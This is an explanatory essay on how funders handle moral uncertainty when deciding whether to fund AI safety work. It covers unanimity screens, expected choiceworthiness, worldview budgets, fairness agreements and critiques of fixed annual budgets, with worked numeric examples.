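# Worldview diversification and moral parliaments in funding AI safety

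## Why moral views disagree about AI safety grants, and what a unanimity rule does

Worldview diversification and moral parliaments are methods for deciding what to fund when nobody can settle which moral view is correct. Worldview diversification divides money among several outlooks the funder finds plausible. A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which delegates represent different moral views and reach a joint decision. Both methods are relevant to funding AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People with different moral views disagree about which of that work deserves money, and some think parts of it do damage.

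The underlying problem is moral uncertainty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines as uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than morally relevant facts. A donor can learn from a trial whether a malaria drug works, but not whether making future lives possible is as good as saving people who already exist. Philosophers express such uncertainty in credences, which are degrees of confidence in a view, from 0 to 100%. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that moral credences should guide action. They hold that what people ought to do depends on the moral truth, whatever they believe about it. The usual reply is that a grant committee has to decide even though nobody can look up the moral truth.

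Funders tend to speak of worldviews instead of moral theories. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses the word for a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs combine moral, factual and methodological views that are hard to separate. For example, two donors may both think that the far future matters most, but one funds work against global catastrophes while the other funds only measurable help for people today, having concluded that effects on the far future are too hard to predict. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview that extends moral concern beyond humans.

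### One grant, four verdicts

A donor might hope to lower the chance that a very capable AI wipes out humanity by funding alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. To set aside the factual question of whether the grant would help, we can assume everyone agrees that it lowers this chance by a small amount.

A total utilitarian ranks outcomes by their total welfare, whenever that welfare occurs. Extinction would prevent every good life that might have followed, so on this view even a tiny reduction in the risk has enormous value if the future would be good on the whole. Karnofsky notes that total utilitarianism can rank work on global catastrophic risks far above other causes when combined with some further premises and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argument about how much value the future could hold.

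Somebody who counts only people alive now also wants to avoid extinction, which would kill all of them. But this view gives no weight to future generations, so the benefits of advanced AI to living people matter much more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that living people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could raise this to 1,400 by defeating ageing. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption. If people who survived the launch could expect only 60 more years on average, the threshold would be 33%.

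That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile. The wait is usually less than ten years, because about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime, but it can be longer if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. So a person with this view supports the alignment grant if it makes AI safer without delaying it much, and opposes safety work that causes a long delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom adopts this view for the sake of the analysis and leaves the interests of future generations to later work.

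People with suffering-focused views, which put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, disagree about whether the grant does a little good or a little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues that preventing extinction makes it likelier that there will be a future, possibly one that involves settling space, but often does not reliably make that future better. The essay imagines an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. For a total utilitarian, this is almost negligible, because it adds one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. For someone whose priority is suffering, it is a catastrophe larger than anything in human history. Solving alignment also appears neither sufficient nor necessary to avert astronomical suffering from AI, according to the center's *Beginner's guide to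 reducing s-risks*. Other suffering-focused writers think that alignment work probably does more good than harm, since an AI outside human control might create suffering on a vast scale.

If a moral view counts animals, its verdict on AI safety grants depends on how human survival affects them. Humans who survive might keep factory farms for centuries or close them. An AI that killed all humans might also kill the other animals or leave them alone, and whether their continued existence is good depends on how bad their lives are. *Conflicting Effects of Existential Risk Mitigation* therefore separates human extinction from animal extinction and from the risk of mass suffering. It lists alignment among the kinds of work that seem to reduce the risks of both extinction and mass suffering from AI. An animal advocate would welcome the lower risk of mass suffering, but could see the lower extinction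 risk as good or bad.

People who agree that a project does good can still disagree greatly about how much. Karnofsky compares a malaria charity that saves a year of human life for about $100 with campaigns that spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of a life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 hen-years. A donor who values hen-years and human years equally should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. A donor who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen-year should still think they do 100 times as much, while one who thinks that hens do not suffer in a way that matters should think the campaigns worthless. Coefficient Giving observes that such rankings depend almost entirely on moral assumptions and hardly at all on new data.

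### Funding only what every view approves

A cautious funder might respond by paying only for projects that every plausible moral view counts as an improvement. This rule is a unanimity screen. To state it exactly, write pᵢ for the funder's credence in view i and Vᵢ(x) for the choiceworthiness of project x on that view, meaning how strongly the view favours it. Write b for the baseline, here doing nothing, and c for a cut-off below which the funder ignores a view. Project x passes if

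Vᵢ(x) − Vᵢ(b) > 0 for every view i with pᵢ > c.

This is the strict version, which requires a project to be better than doing nothing on every view. The weak version replaces > with ≥, so a project passes as long as it is not worse than doing nothing on any view. If it is also better on at least one view, it is a Pareto improvement on doing nothing.

The choice of version and the other settings both matter. Suppose a funder has 45% credence in total utilitarianism, 30% in the view that counts only living people, 15% in a suffering-focused view and 10% in an animal-inclusive one. The alignment grant scores positive on the first two views, negative on the suffering-focused view and zero on the animal-inclusive one.

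| Setting | Strict screen | Weak screen |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 5% | Fails | Fails |
| Cut-off at 5%, but the suffering-focused score is a plus | Fails | Passes |
| Cut-off at 5%, with the suffering-focused view split into five variants at 3% each | Fails | Passes |
| Cut-off at 20% | Passes | Passes |

The third row is awkward because the objections no longer count, even though nobody has changed their mind. The funder has listed five versions of a view separately, and each now falls below the cut-off.

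Whether a grant passes depends on the baseline as much as on the cut-off. "Doing nothing" may mean leaving the money in the bank. But if the money would otherwise buy bed nets, the alignment grant has to beat bed nets on every view, and someone who counts only living people may well prefer the nets. If another donor would have paid for the research anyway, the grant changes little and all four scores move towards zero, which is enough to fail the strict screen. We can't decide which comparison is right from the facts alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* when they need a starting point for bargaining between moral theories, and they list "doing nothing" as only one of several candidates.

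The screen still has attractions. Nobody who holds one of the listed views can complain that the funder made the world worse by their own standards. The reasoning resembles a familiar argument in *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* that someone unsure whether eating meat is wrong can eat vegetables, which is permissible whichever theory is true. It also has a precedent in the seventeenth century, when the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, taught, against the more permissive Jesuits, that people should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong.

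The screen's other advantage is that it uses only the sign of each score, so the funder never has to say how many units of value on one view equal a unit on another. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) defends a related principle of dominance, under which people should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory they find at all credible. This principle is hard to dispute, and it also doesn't require converting units of value between theories.

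But the screen goes well beyond dominance. When a project is better than nothing on one view and worse on another, dominance gives no verdict, while the screen always rejects the project. The screen never applies the same test to inaction. A total utilitarian would see turning down the alignment grant as a grave loss, yet under the screen a slight objection from a view at 6% credence is enough to block it. The meal is a poor model because choosing the vegetables is safe on every theory, whereas some theories see serious harm in leaving an AI safety budget unspent.

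### Following one theory, or averaging them all

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty mostly discuss rules that do not wait for agreement. The simplest is "my favourite theory":

choose the x with the highest Vₖ(x), where k is the theory with the largest credence.

The rule is easy to apply and needs no exchange rate, but it ignores every theory except the one with the most credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the case of someone with 51% credence that option A is slightly better than B and 49% credence that A is enormously worse, where the rule picks A. Like the cut-off, the rule also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a person who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, split evenly over ten variants, and 10% confident in egoism. Each variant gets only 9%, so the rule follows egoism.

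Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory but has since given it up because of cases like the following. Someone has equal credence in two theories and expects news that will shift the credences to, say, 60/40 in one direction or the other. They will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on its rival, and an option worth 4 on both. If they follow My Favourite Theory, they will take the first option whichever way the news goes. But if a given theory is true, the news has a 60% chance of favouring it and a 40% chance of favouring its rival, so by that theory's standard this policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the second option is worth 4. The rule therefore leads to a plan with lower expected value on both theories, which violates dominance. Gustafsson shows that several other rules that avoid comparing theories have the same flaw.

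The main rival is maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend at book length. It treats moral doubt the way standard decision theory treats doubt about facts:

choose the x with the highest p₁V₁(x) + p₂V₂(x) + … + pₙVₙ(x).

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which soup kitchens do five times as much good as deworming. If d per cent of the money goes to deworming, the split scores 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. The average weighted by credence is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when d is 100. Maximising this average therefore gives deworming all the money, although the donor is 40% confident that this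 is the wrong choice.

That sum assumes that a point on one theory's scale equals a point on the other's. The problem of whether anyone can justify this assumption is called intertheoretic comparison. Gustafsson illustrates it with total and average utilitarianism. If one unit of average welfare counts the same as one unit of total welfare, the average view carries almost no weight in most choices, and any other rate looks arbitrary. Some philosophers set the rate using something the theories share, such as a good that counts in both. MacAskill and colleagues argue for a universal scale that all theories share. Others rescale the theories statistically, for instance by giving each one's scores the same variance over all possible options, but someone then has to decide how to weight infinitely many options. None of these approaches has won general agreement, and it is hard to see how any of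 them could compare a theory of absolute prohibitions with one that adds up welfare.

Where comparison succeeds, MEC is prone to fanaticism, meaning that a tiny credence in a view with very high stakes can determine the decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is almost certain that money should go to bed nets, but has a tiny credence in a religion on which saving one soul is astronomically better than saving a life. The same problem can arise with AI safety. Suppose a donor assigns a life today the same value on the total utilitarian view as on the view that counts only living people, and treats a future life as equally valuable on the total view. If the future could hold 10³⁵ happy people, a one-in-a-billion credence in total utilitarianism would make a one-in-a-trillion cut in extinction risk better, according to MEC, than saving a billion people for certain.

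Many people find this absurd, but the ways of avoiding it have their own problems. Ignoring tiny probabilities goes wrong when many of them add up. Putting a ceiling on value implies that saving one more life can matter less because others are already safe. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open whether fanaticism is a mistake or an unwelcome truth.

Other methods give several views some influence without requiring them all to agree. A funder can divide its money into worldview budgets and spend each by that worldview's standards. It can also let several advisers each allocate a share of the money. In a moral parliament, imagined delegates debate and vote, with seats assigned to each view in proportion to credence in it. In bargaining models, representatives of the views trade, and each accepts a deal only if it is at least as good as what would happen without one.

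## Dividing a budget between worldviews

A longtermist budget gives great weight to effects on people who may live in the far future. Under worldview diversification, the staff who run that budget can fund the alignment grant that failed the unanimity screen if they think it is the best use of their share. Colleagues with a suffering-focused view may object but cannot veto it.

Karnofsky proposed in 2016 that a funder put significant resources behind every worldview it finds highly plausible, but he didn't say how much each should get. Open Philanthropy sketched a procedure in its 2018 update on how it chose causes. It preferred to divide its money into buckets rather than follow what it called the default approach, in which a funder scores every possible grant on one scale and pays for the best. It expected the default approach to send nearly all its money to a single worldview.

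It mainly considered three worldviews. Longtermists judge a grant by whether it improves civilisation's long-run prospects. Near-termists look for good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. They divide into a human-centric camp, which gives animals no weight, and an animal-inclusive camp, which gives most fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of the weight it gives a human.

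Staff set a separate bar for each bucket by comparing a possible grant with what the last dollar in that bucket would otherwise fund. An AI safety project in the longtermist bucket therefore competes with pandemic preparedness and never directly with bed nets. Funders have offered several arguments for working this way. Some justify a large share for each worldview, others justify only a small one, and one does not justify separate budgets at all.

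### When extra money does less and less

Karnofsky begins with the case against splitting a budget. With perfect information, a funder would probably find that one worldview led to much better grants than the rest, which suggests backing the best guess. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but nothing especially terrible happens to a philanthropist whose grants achieve nothing. Karnofsky therefore thinks a funder should maximise the expected amount of good and accept the risk of doing none.

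The first grants in a field usually do more than later ones. In 2016, Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk, and that beyond this point ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. The threshold for AI safety has probably changed since then. Cash transfers to poor people are an exception, because a funder can give far more of them before the returns fall.

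In a footnote, Karnofsky gives an example with ten worldviews. Spending $Y on any of nine of them does an amount of good X, while spending $Y on the tenth does 5X. A funder with $10Y who divides it evenly does 5X + 9X = 14X. Spending it all on the tenth does only 10X, assuming that ten times the money doubles the good done. Under the same assumption, if the tenth is r times as good as each of the others, an even split does (r + 9)X and concentration does 2rX, so the even split does more good whenever r is below 9.

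Someone maximising expected value would move money away from an even spread until the last dollar did equal good everywhere. If ten times the money always produces twice the results, the good done grows with roughly the 0.3 power of spending. The best plan then gives the favourite ten times as much as each of the others, about 53% of the budget against 5% each, and does 15.7X of good. But if the favourite is 1,000 times as good as each of the others, the same formula leaves the other nine with less than 0.05% of the money between them.

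Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. But large gaps are easy to find, such as the one between hen campaigns and malaria charities. He replies that the plausible worldviews seem roughly comparable once one accounts for doubts about the whole method of calculation. No calculation supports this judgement, and many longtermists reject it.

Another of Karnofsky's footnotes supposes that the estimates contain errors, so that one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. Spreading the money now does at least 1,008X of good, while concentrating it does about 208X in expectation. Spreading has a larger advantage than before because the worldviews now have nearly equal expected values. Each has a 10% chance of being the 1,000X worldview, so the favourite is worth 104X per $Y in expectation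 and each of the others about 101X. Diminishing returns favour spreading most strongly when a funder can barely tell which option is best.

A funder could support many causes without separate budgets by comparing all grants on one scale and allowing for diminishing returns. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *The train to crazy town* (2026), prefers separate budgets because people reason badly about abstract arguments with huge stakes. Under MEC, the whole budget can go to one mistaken worldview with enormous stakes, whereas separate budgets limit the loss to that worldview's share. Chappell allows that MEC may suit ideal agents but considers it too risky for everyone else.

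One reader of the essay replied that MEC with a proper model of falling returns might spread money in a more principled way than worldview diversification does today. Another thought that almost no donors in effective altruism, the movement to find out how to do the most good, give enough for their returns to fall at all. Karnofsky likewise does not think it makes sense for someone giving $100,000 a year to diversify in this way. Chappell's argument still holds for small donors, who can be just as wrong about the far future as large ones.

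### When there is no common scale

Coefficient Giving now considers incommensurability the most compelling reason to diversify. Two worldviews are incommensurable if there is no shared scale for comparing the good that each recognises. Coefficient Giving admits that this position is controversial and that a funder who acts on it will not maximise impact by any single standard.

Open Philanthropy illustrated the problem in 2018 with two ways of averaging the human-centric and animal-inclusive views. Method A uses an improved human life as the unit, so an improved chicken's life is worth at least 1% of a unit on the animal-inclusive view and nothing on the human-centric view. Method B uses an improved chicken's life as the unit, so an improved human life is worth at most 100 units on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view.

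The table below applies both methods with 50% credence in each view and one billion as the astronomical number. It uses the same update's hypothetical costs of $1 to improve 1,000 chicken-years through cage-free reforms and $500 to improve one human year through charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly evaluates global health charities.

| | Method A: human years as the unit | Method B: chicken-years as the unit |
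|---|---|---|
| Animal-inclusive view | A chicken-year is worth 0.01 | A human year is worth 100 |
| Human-centric view | A chicken-year is worth 0 | A human year is worth 1 billion |
| Average | A chicken-year is worth 0.005 | A human year is worth about 500 million |
| Better use of a dollar | Cage-free reforms, by 2,500 times | GiveWell's charities, by 1,000 times |

The columns use the same credences and cost estimates, and differ only in which species the funder holds fixed while averaging. Open Philanthropy found method A more intuitive, because more value seems to be at stake in the world as a whole on the animal-inclusive view, but had no clear principle for choosing a method.

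The same difficulty came up in the discussion of Simnegar's *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (2023). The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that an elephant's pain or pleasure may adjust millions of times as many computations in its brain as a fruit fly's does, and that moral weight might depend on this. If a fly's weight is set at one unit, even a 1% credence in that idea makes the elephant's expected weight immense. If the elephant's weight is set at one unit instead, the idea implies that a fly is worth almost nothing, and a 1% credence in it hardly changes the fly's expected weight. Shulman concluded that the research group Rethink Priorities had largely settled its estimates of animals' moral weight in advance by holding the human value fixed. Researchers at Rethink Priorities replied that on some other hypotheses small-brained animals feel more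 intensely, and that an estimate should not depend so heavily on whichever unlikely hypothesis implies the biggest difference.

Open Philanthropy also pointed to disagreements about method. Some people are human-centric because they distrust explicit guesses about the moral weight of chickens. Averaging their view with others means making such a guess and following it, which assumes that they are wrong. Near-termists who distrust speculation about the far future have the same complaint about a calculation that favors spending everything on AI safety because the far future is so large. This is a good argument against settling every dispute with an average. But it would also justify giving a budget to someone who distrusts statistics in general, so a funder still has to judge which kinds of distrust are reasonable.

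If two worldviews cannot be compared, a funder can picture them as two people with different goals who have to share some money. Incommensurability does not determine how to divide it, though an even split is a natural first attempt at fairness. The argument for sharing is much weaker if MacAskill and colleagues are right that all moral theories share a universal scale.

### What people would agree to before knowing who is rich

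Karnofsky also imagines people whose values would still differ however much they learned. They negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, knowing what they value but not how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the others will put some money into each person's most important cause, up to the point where returns fall steeply.

Suppose one of ten people will be chosen at random to receive $10Y. If the winner keeps it all, the winner's cause gets 2X of good and the other causes get nothing. If the winner shares it, every cause gets X, so the winner's cause gets half of what it could have had. Before the draw, each person has a one-in-ten chance of 2X if the winner will keep the money, which is worth 0.2X on average, and a guaranteed X if the winner will share it.

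Each person judges the deal by their own standards, so it works even if their values have no common scale and even if one of them thinks the stakes are 1,000 times higher than the others do. But it depends on diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, keeping would also be worth X on average, and only people who disliked risk would have a reason to sign.

A bigger weakness is that nobody actually made the agreement, so a rich funder who refuses to share breaks no promise and has to be persuaded that a hypothetical agreement matters. The agreement also covers causes that the funder finds silly, since the other parties value those causes as much as the funder values its own. Karnofsky applies it only to worldviews that Open Philanthropy found appealing, which is sensible for a funder but is not what ten strangers would have negotiated. It is also unclear who counts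 as a party. Karnofsky speaks of people for simplicity, but says that the idea could in theory extend to the value systems of animals.

### Keeping options open

Building a programme takes years, so a funder that has already hired specialists in several fields and learned who does good work there can expand quickly when a different worldview starts to look stronger to it. Karnofsky calls this option value. It gives a funder that is sceptical about AI risk a reason to keep some AI safety staff.

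A small team with enough grant money to learn from would preserve most of the option value of funding AI safety, so option value is not a reason to give the cause 30% of the budget. Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues who know enough to give useful feedback, and expected rapidly diminishing returns from adding more people.

Karnofsky adds that diversification lets staff apply lessons from one field in another, makes the funder's advice useful to donors with many different outlooks, and helps the press see what the funder cares about. In 2018 Open Philanthropy worried that going all in on animal causes would tie its hopes of influencing other philanthropists to one small and unusual field. Simnegar answered that giving animals most of the near-term money is very different from going all in. In several years, Open Philanthropy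 had already given most of its longtermist money to AI risk, a controversial cause, without obvious damage to its influence.

Dividing a budget between causes can also help a funder judge its own choices. A funder that makes only long-shot bets on AI risk may never learn whether it chooses well, because even good bets of this kind could all fail. If it funds ten different causes, it can hope for one or two successes, and having none would be a reason to doubt its choices.

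A donor could take this thought too far and split money just to feel sure of having achieved something. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that people who are risk-averse about the difference they make can collectively defeat their own purposes. For example, 1,000 donors might each choose between saving one life for certain and taking an independent 50% chance of saving three. Cautious donors will all choose the certain life and save 1,000 people. If they all gambled, they would almost certainly save between 1,350 and 1,650. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the paper as a rare critical discussion by philosophers of proportional giving.

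The criticism applies to anyone who diversifies for reassurance, but not to Karnofsky, who wants funders to be neutral about risk and values a visible success for what they can learn from it. Pooling gambles also helps less when the bets are on worldviews, because the chances aren't independent and all longtermist donors are wrong if longtermism is a mistake.

### Setting the shares

The simplest rule gives every worldview the same amount. Open Philanthropy called this blunt and unprincipled, and used it only as a starting point. One problem is that the result depends on how the funder counts worldviews. If a worldview can be longtermist or near-termist, and either human-centric or animal-inclusive, there are four worldviews. Two of them are longtermist, so an equal split gives longtermist work 50%. Open Philanthropy thought it could treat those two as one, because they recommend much the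 same grants. An equal split between the resulting three gives longtermist work 33%, even though the funder's confidence in longtermism hasn't changed.

A proportional split avoids this by giving each worldview a share of the money equal to the funder's credence in it. The merged longtermist view gets the combined credence of both versions. Open Philanthropy suggested reading credence as the probability that one would endorse a worldview after long and careful reflection.

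Kaczmarek and colleagues find the proportional split attractive in simple cases but describe two problems with it. It gives no answer when a choice is all or nothing, since a funder deciding whether to publish a hazardous research finding cannot publish 60% of it. It can also waste money when the worldviews favour opposing actions. Their example is a donor divided equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. Half the money funds a fertility programme that leads to some extra births, and the other half funds contraception that prevents as many. The two effects cancel out, although by the standards of both views, spending everything on bed nets would have been better than nothing. The obvious remedy is to let the two sides coordinate, which requires some form of bargaining.

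Credence also doesn't measure stakes. Open Philanthropy considered a funder with 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B. If B is correct, its best opportunities are 1,000 times as good as A's would be if A were correct. If the funder divides the money by credence alone, B gets 20%. If the funder multiplies credence by stakes, B's weight is 200 and A's is 0.8, so B gets 99.6%. Open Philanthropy expected to choose a split somewhere between the two. For AI safety, this choice could matter more than any other, since longtermists see far more at stake than anyone else does.

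But comparing stakes requires a common scale, which incommensurability rules out. Open Philanthropy was unsure how far incommensurability applies, and gave that as one reason for a compromise. Chappell assumes shares based on credibility alone, and doubts there is a good way to include stakes without letting one worldview swamp the others again. Chappell concedes that the way of setting shares is somewhat arbitrary, and considers this a real drawback.

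### Deals and fairness agreements

Open Philanthropy had another way to move money towards worldviews with unusually good opportunities. It imagined the worldviews as people with different goals who could make deals with each other. For example, longtermists and near-termists might agree to give longtermist buckets extra money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse in the next 100 years seems to rise above X%, and to give near-termist buckets extra if it seems to fall below Y%. Open Philanthropy did not give values for X and Y.

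An invented example shows how both sides can gain. Each side starts with $50 million, and both think high and low risk are equally likely. A longtermist dollar does three units of good if the risk is high and one if it is low, while a near-termist dollar always does one. They agree to move $20 million to the longtermists if the risk is high and $25 million to the near-termists if it is low. The longtermists' expected good rises from 100 million units to 117.5 million, because they get more money when it is most useful to them. The near-termists' expected good rises from 50 million to 52.5 million, because they get more money on average.

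A real funder already knows much about the risk when it sets its budgets, so it is too late for the bet. Open Philanthropy answered this with what it called a fairness agreement, in which the funder follows the deal the worldviews would have made before anyone looked into the facts. Longtermists get more money if the risk of catastrophe is higher than a reasonable person would have guessed in advance. Open Philanthropy thought that its views on AI, if correct, made the present an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, and that few other philanthropists were working on such risks. Both points favoured a bigger longtermist budget.

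A similar agreement could take account of what other philanthropists do. Suppose a funder finds two worldviews equally appealing and then learns that 99% of the world's philanthropy effectively follows one of them. The funder could give more of its own money to the other. Chappell similarly suggests that individual donors may do best to give everything to the most neglected cause they believe in, because this makes society's giving as a whole more balanced.

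The weak point is the imagined starting position, which requires estimating how much risk a reasonable person would have expected a century ago, before nuclear weapons or computers. A longtermist who picks a low figure can claim a large transfer, and a near-termist who picks a high one can refuse it. Since the risks are already known, neither side faces any penalty for choosing the figure that suits it. Open Philanthropy said it was quite unsettled about how to identify such deals. It mentioned formal rules that might help, such as minimizing the largest proportional sacrifice by any side, but did not adopt one.

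### Top-ups, and who decides

The 2018 plan kept some money outside the three worldviews. Open Philanthropy wanted at least about 10% to go to what it called straightforward charity, meaning help for people in need that does not depend on exotic claims. If the rest of the process gave such charities 6%, the funder would add four percentage points, and if they already had 12%, it would add nothing. Half of the 10% was to go out steadily every year, while the other half could wait for the best moment.

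The reasons were partly about character. The update says that its author would instinctively distrust a philanthropist who gave nothing to plainly good causes if they themselves knew less about AI risk. Other board members did not share this reasoning but worried about deceiving themselves if all their giving was ambitious and speculative. Open Philanthropy also wanted at least $50 million a year to go to each of scientific research and policy work, because expertise in these areas would be useful whichever worldview turned out to be right.

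These are sensible worries for an institution, but they have little to do with moral uncertainty, since someone certain of longtermism could share all of them. Acting on them also takes money from the same budget, so a 10% floor for straightforward charity can reduce funding for AI safety even if the funder's credence in longtermism has not changed.

To combine these considerations, Open Philanthropy planned to have interested staff write down the shares they would choose, compare their reasons, and perhaps enter their assumptions in a shared spreadsheet that would show the median. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation Good Ventures gave away money with Open Philanthropy's help, would make the final decision. They would phase in large changes over several years so that specialist staff could plan. Coefficient Giving still bases shares broadly on how credible it finds each worldview,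 and says it has no precise formula for balancing them.

### The outlier opportunity

Another argument for separate budgets starts from an intuition about particular grants, which Open Philanthropy called the outlier opportunities principle. Under this principle, a funder should make a grant if it would do an unusually large amount of good by one plausible worldview's standards and give up only an ordinary amount by another's.

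This example uses the same prices as before. A funder has $100 million to divide between cage-free reforms and GiveWell's charities, and values a chicken-year at 0.5% of a human year. A dollar spent on the reforms then does as much good as improving five human years, 2,500 times as much as a dollar given to GiveWell's charities. The reforms can absorb the whole $100 million. Then someone discovers a promising treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million human years for $1 million, and nobody else will pay for it.

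The treatment improves two human years per dollar. It is 1,000 times as good as GiveWell's charities but only 40% as good as the cage-free reforms, so under the default approach the funder turns it down. From a human-centric point of view, however, the $1 million grant does ten times as much good as giving the entire $100 million to GiveWell's charities, which would improve 200,000 human years. On the animal-inclusive view, the grant gives up less than 1% of the good that the $100 million could do. Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for making the grant. It thought the principle was even more relevant to longtermism, since people who accept longtermist calculations would pass up almost any opportunity to help people today.

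The example is persuasive, but it supports only a modest reserve for each worldview, released when something exceptional turns up. If the funder gives the human-centric view half the money, that budget will pay for the $1 million treatment and have $49 million left. Spent on GiveWell's charities, the remainder would improve 98,000 human years, when it could have improved 49 billion chicken-years. Someone who finds the $1 million grant obviously right might well object to spending the other $49 million this way. Open Philanthropy itself suggested that the first money for a worldview, enough to hire staff and fund the very best projects, might often count as an outlier opportunity.

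The principle can also favour AI safety. If a near-termist funder found an unusually promising and cheap alignment project that nobody else would support, the funder would have a reason to pay for it, even without agreeing that the far future matters most.

### What fixed budgets waste

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows that a funder who gives each cause the same sum every year will miss chances to do more for every cause, because opportunities vary from year to year. Suppose one year is good for AI safety and poor for global health, and the next year is the reverse. The table shows what an additional $1 million would achieve for each cause in each year, in units specific to each field.

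| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Best unfunded grant: 10 units | Weakest funded grant: 4 units |
| Global health | Weakest funded grant: 2 units | Best unfunded grant: 6 units |

In year one the funder buys two units of health when it could have had ten units of AI safety, as though a unit of health were worth at least five of AI safety. In year two it buys four units of AI safety when it could have had six of health, as though a unit of AI safety were worth at least 1.5 of health. These exchange rates contradict each other. If the funder instead moves $1 million from health to AI safety in year one and $1 million from AI safety to health in year two, it ends up with six more units of AI safety and four more of health, which is a Pareto improvement.

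Saying that AI safety and health can't be measured on a common scale does not answer the objection, because Sempere's swap only compares grants within each field. Both sides come out ahead by their own standards.

A better reply is that the problem comes from rigid annual sums, not separate budgets. Sempere agrees, and accepts that more elaborate versions can fix it by allowing trades. Open Philanthropy had already proposed deals in 2018, and wanted the staff running each bucket to decide whether to spend now or save. In the example, the health team could lend $1 million to the AI safety team until year two. But Open Philanthropy also valued stable budgets because they help specialists plan and build relationships, and every year of stability risks some of the waste Sempere describes.

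Sempere still regards trading as a patch. Negotiated exchange rates depend on who bargains well or refuses to budge, and Sempere suspects that a funder would often do better to ask how much it values one outcome relative to another, though this would take much better estimates than anyone has. Sempere rates estimation as fairly advanced in global health, just beginning in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative longtermist work, which includes much of AI safety. Sempere thinks better methods would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. That seems worth trying, but more research would not settle whether a funder should hold the value of the chicken or the human fixed when it averages.

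### Where one worldview ends and another begins

Everything so far takes the list of worldviews as given, but the list strongly affects who gets money. Simnegar argued in 2023 that Open Philanthropy should shift most of its near-term funding to animal welfare over several years. Using Rethink Priorities' moral weights, Simnegar estimated that the average cage-free campaign does about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Even a donor who thinks pleasure and pain are only a small part of welfare, or who values human welfare much more than animal welfare, would favour the campaigns.

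Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that Open Philanthropy estimated the gap to be within a factor of ten. It used lower moral weights for animals, and it thought new animal grants were about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis Simnegar relied on, because the strongest campaigns already had funding. Oehlsen also said that human and animal work each had a separate bar for funding, and that Open Philanthropy was unsure whether it should aim for the last dollar spent in each area to do equal good.

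The disagreement is mainly about that last uncertainty. If human-centric and animal-inclusive near-termism are separate worldviews, each gets a share however large the gap is. If they are two guesses about how much a chicken matters, the funder should average them, which under method A gives animals most of the money. Open Philanthropy chose between these approaches partly by the kind of disagreement. It was willing to give a budget to people who think that humans have special obligations to other humans, or who distrust estimates of moral weight, but it thought ordinary probabilities were appropriate for the factual question of whether animals are conscious. By the same reasoning, two longtermists who disagree only about how likely an AI catastrophe is should pool their evidence and settle on a probability instead of getting separate budgets.

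Chappell doubts that a human-only near-termist view has good philosophical foundations, and would instead divide the budget among three aims: reducing suffering, reliably building up humanity's capacities, and backing long shots with very high potential impact. The case for funding global health would then be that healthy people contribute to their societies. Care for the dying would have to compete with animal welfare as a way of reducing suffering. This division depends on questions such as how far to trust explicit calculations of expected value, which Chappell considers more open than whether species matters in itself.

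Critics pointed out that most people who give to global health want to save lives, not build capacity. They added that a funder whose real aim was capacity might have to favour education over infant survival, or productive people over the very poor. Chappell replied that help costs so much less in poor countries that priorities would change less than critics feared, and that saving infants is a very cheap way to build capacity.

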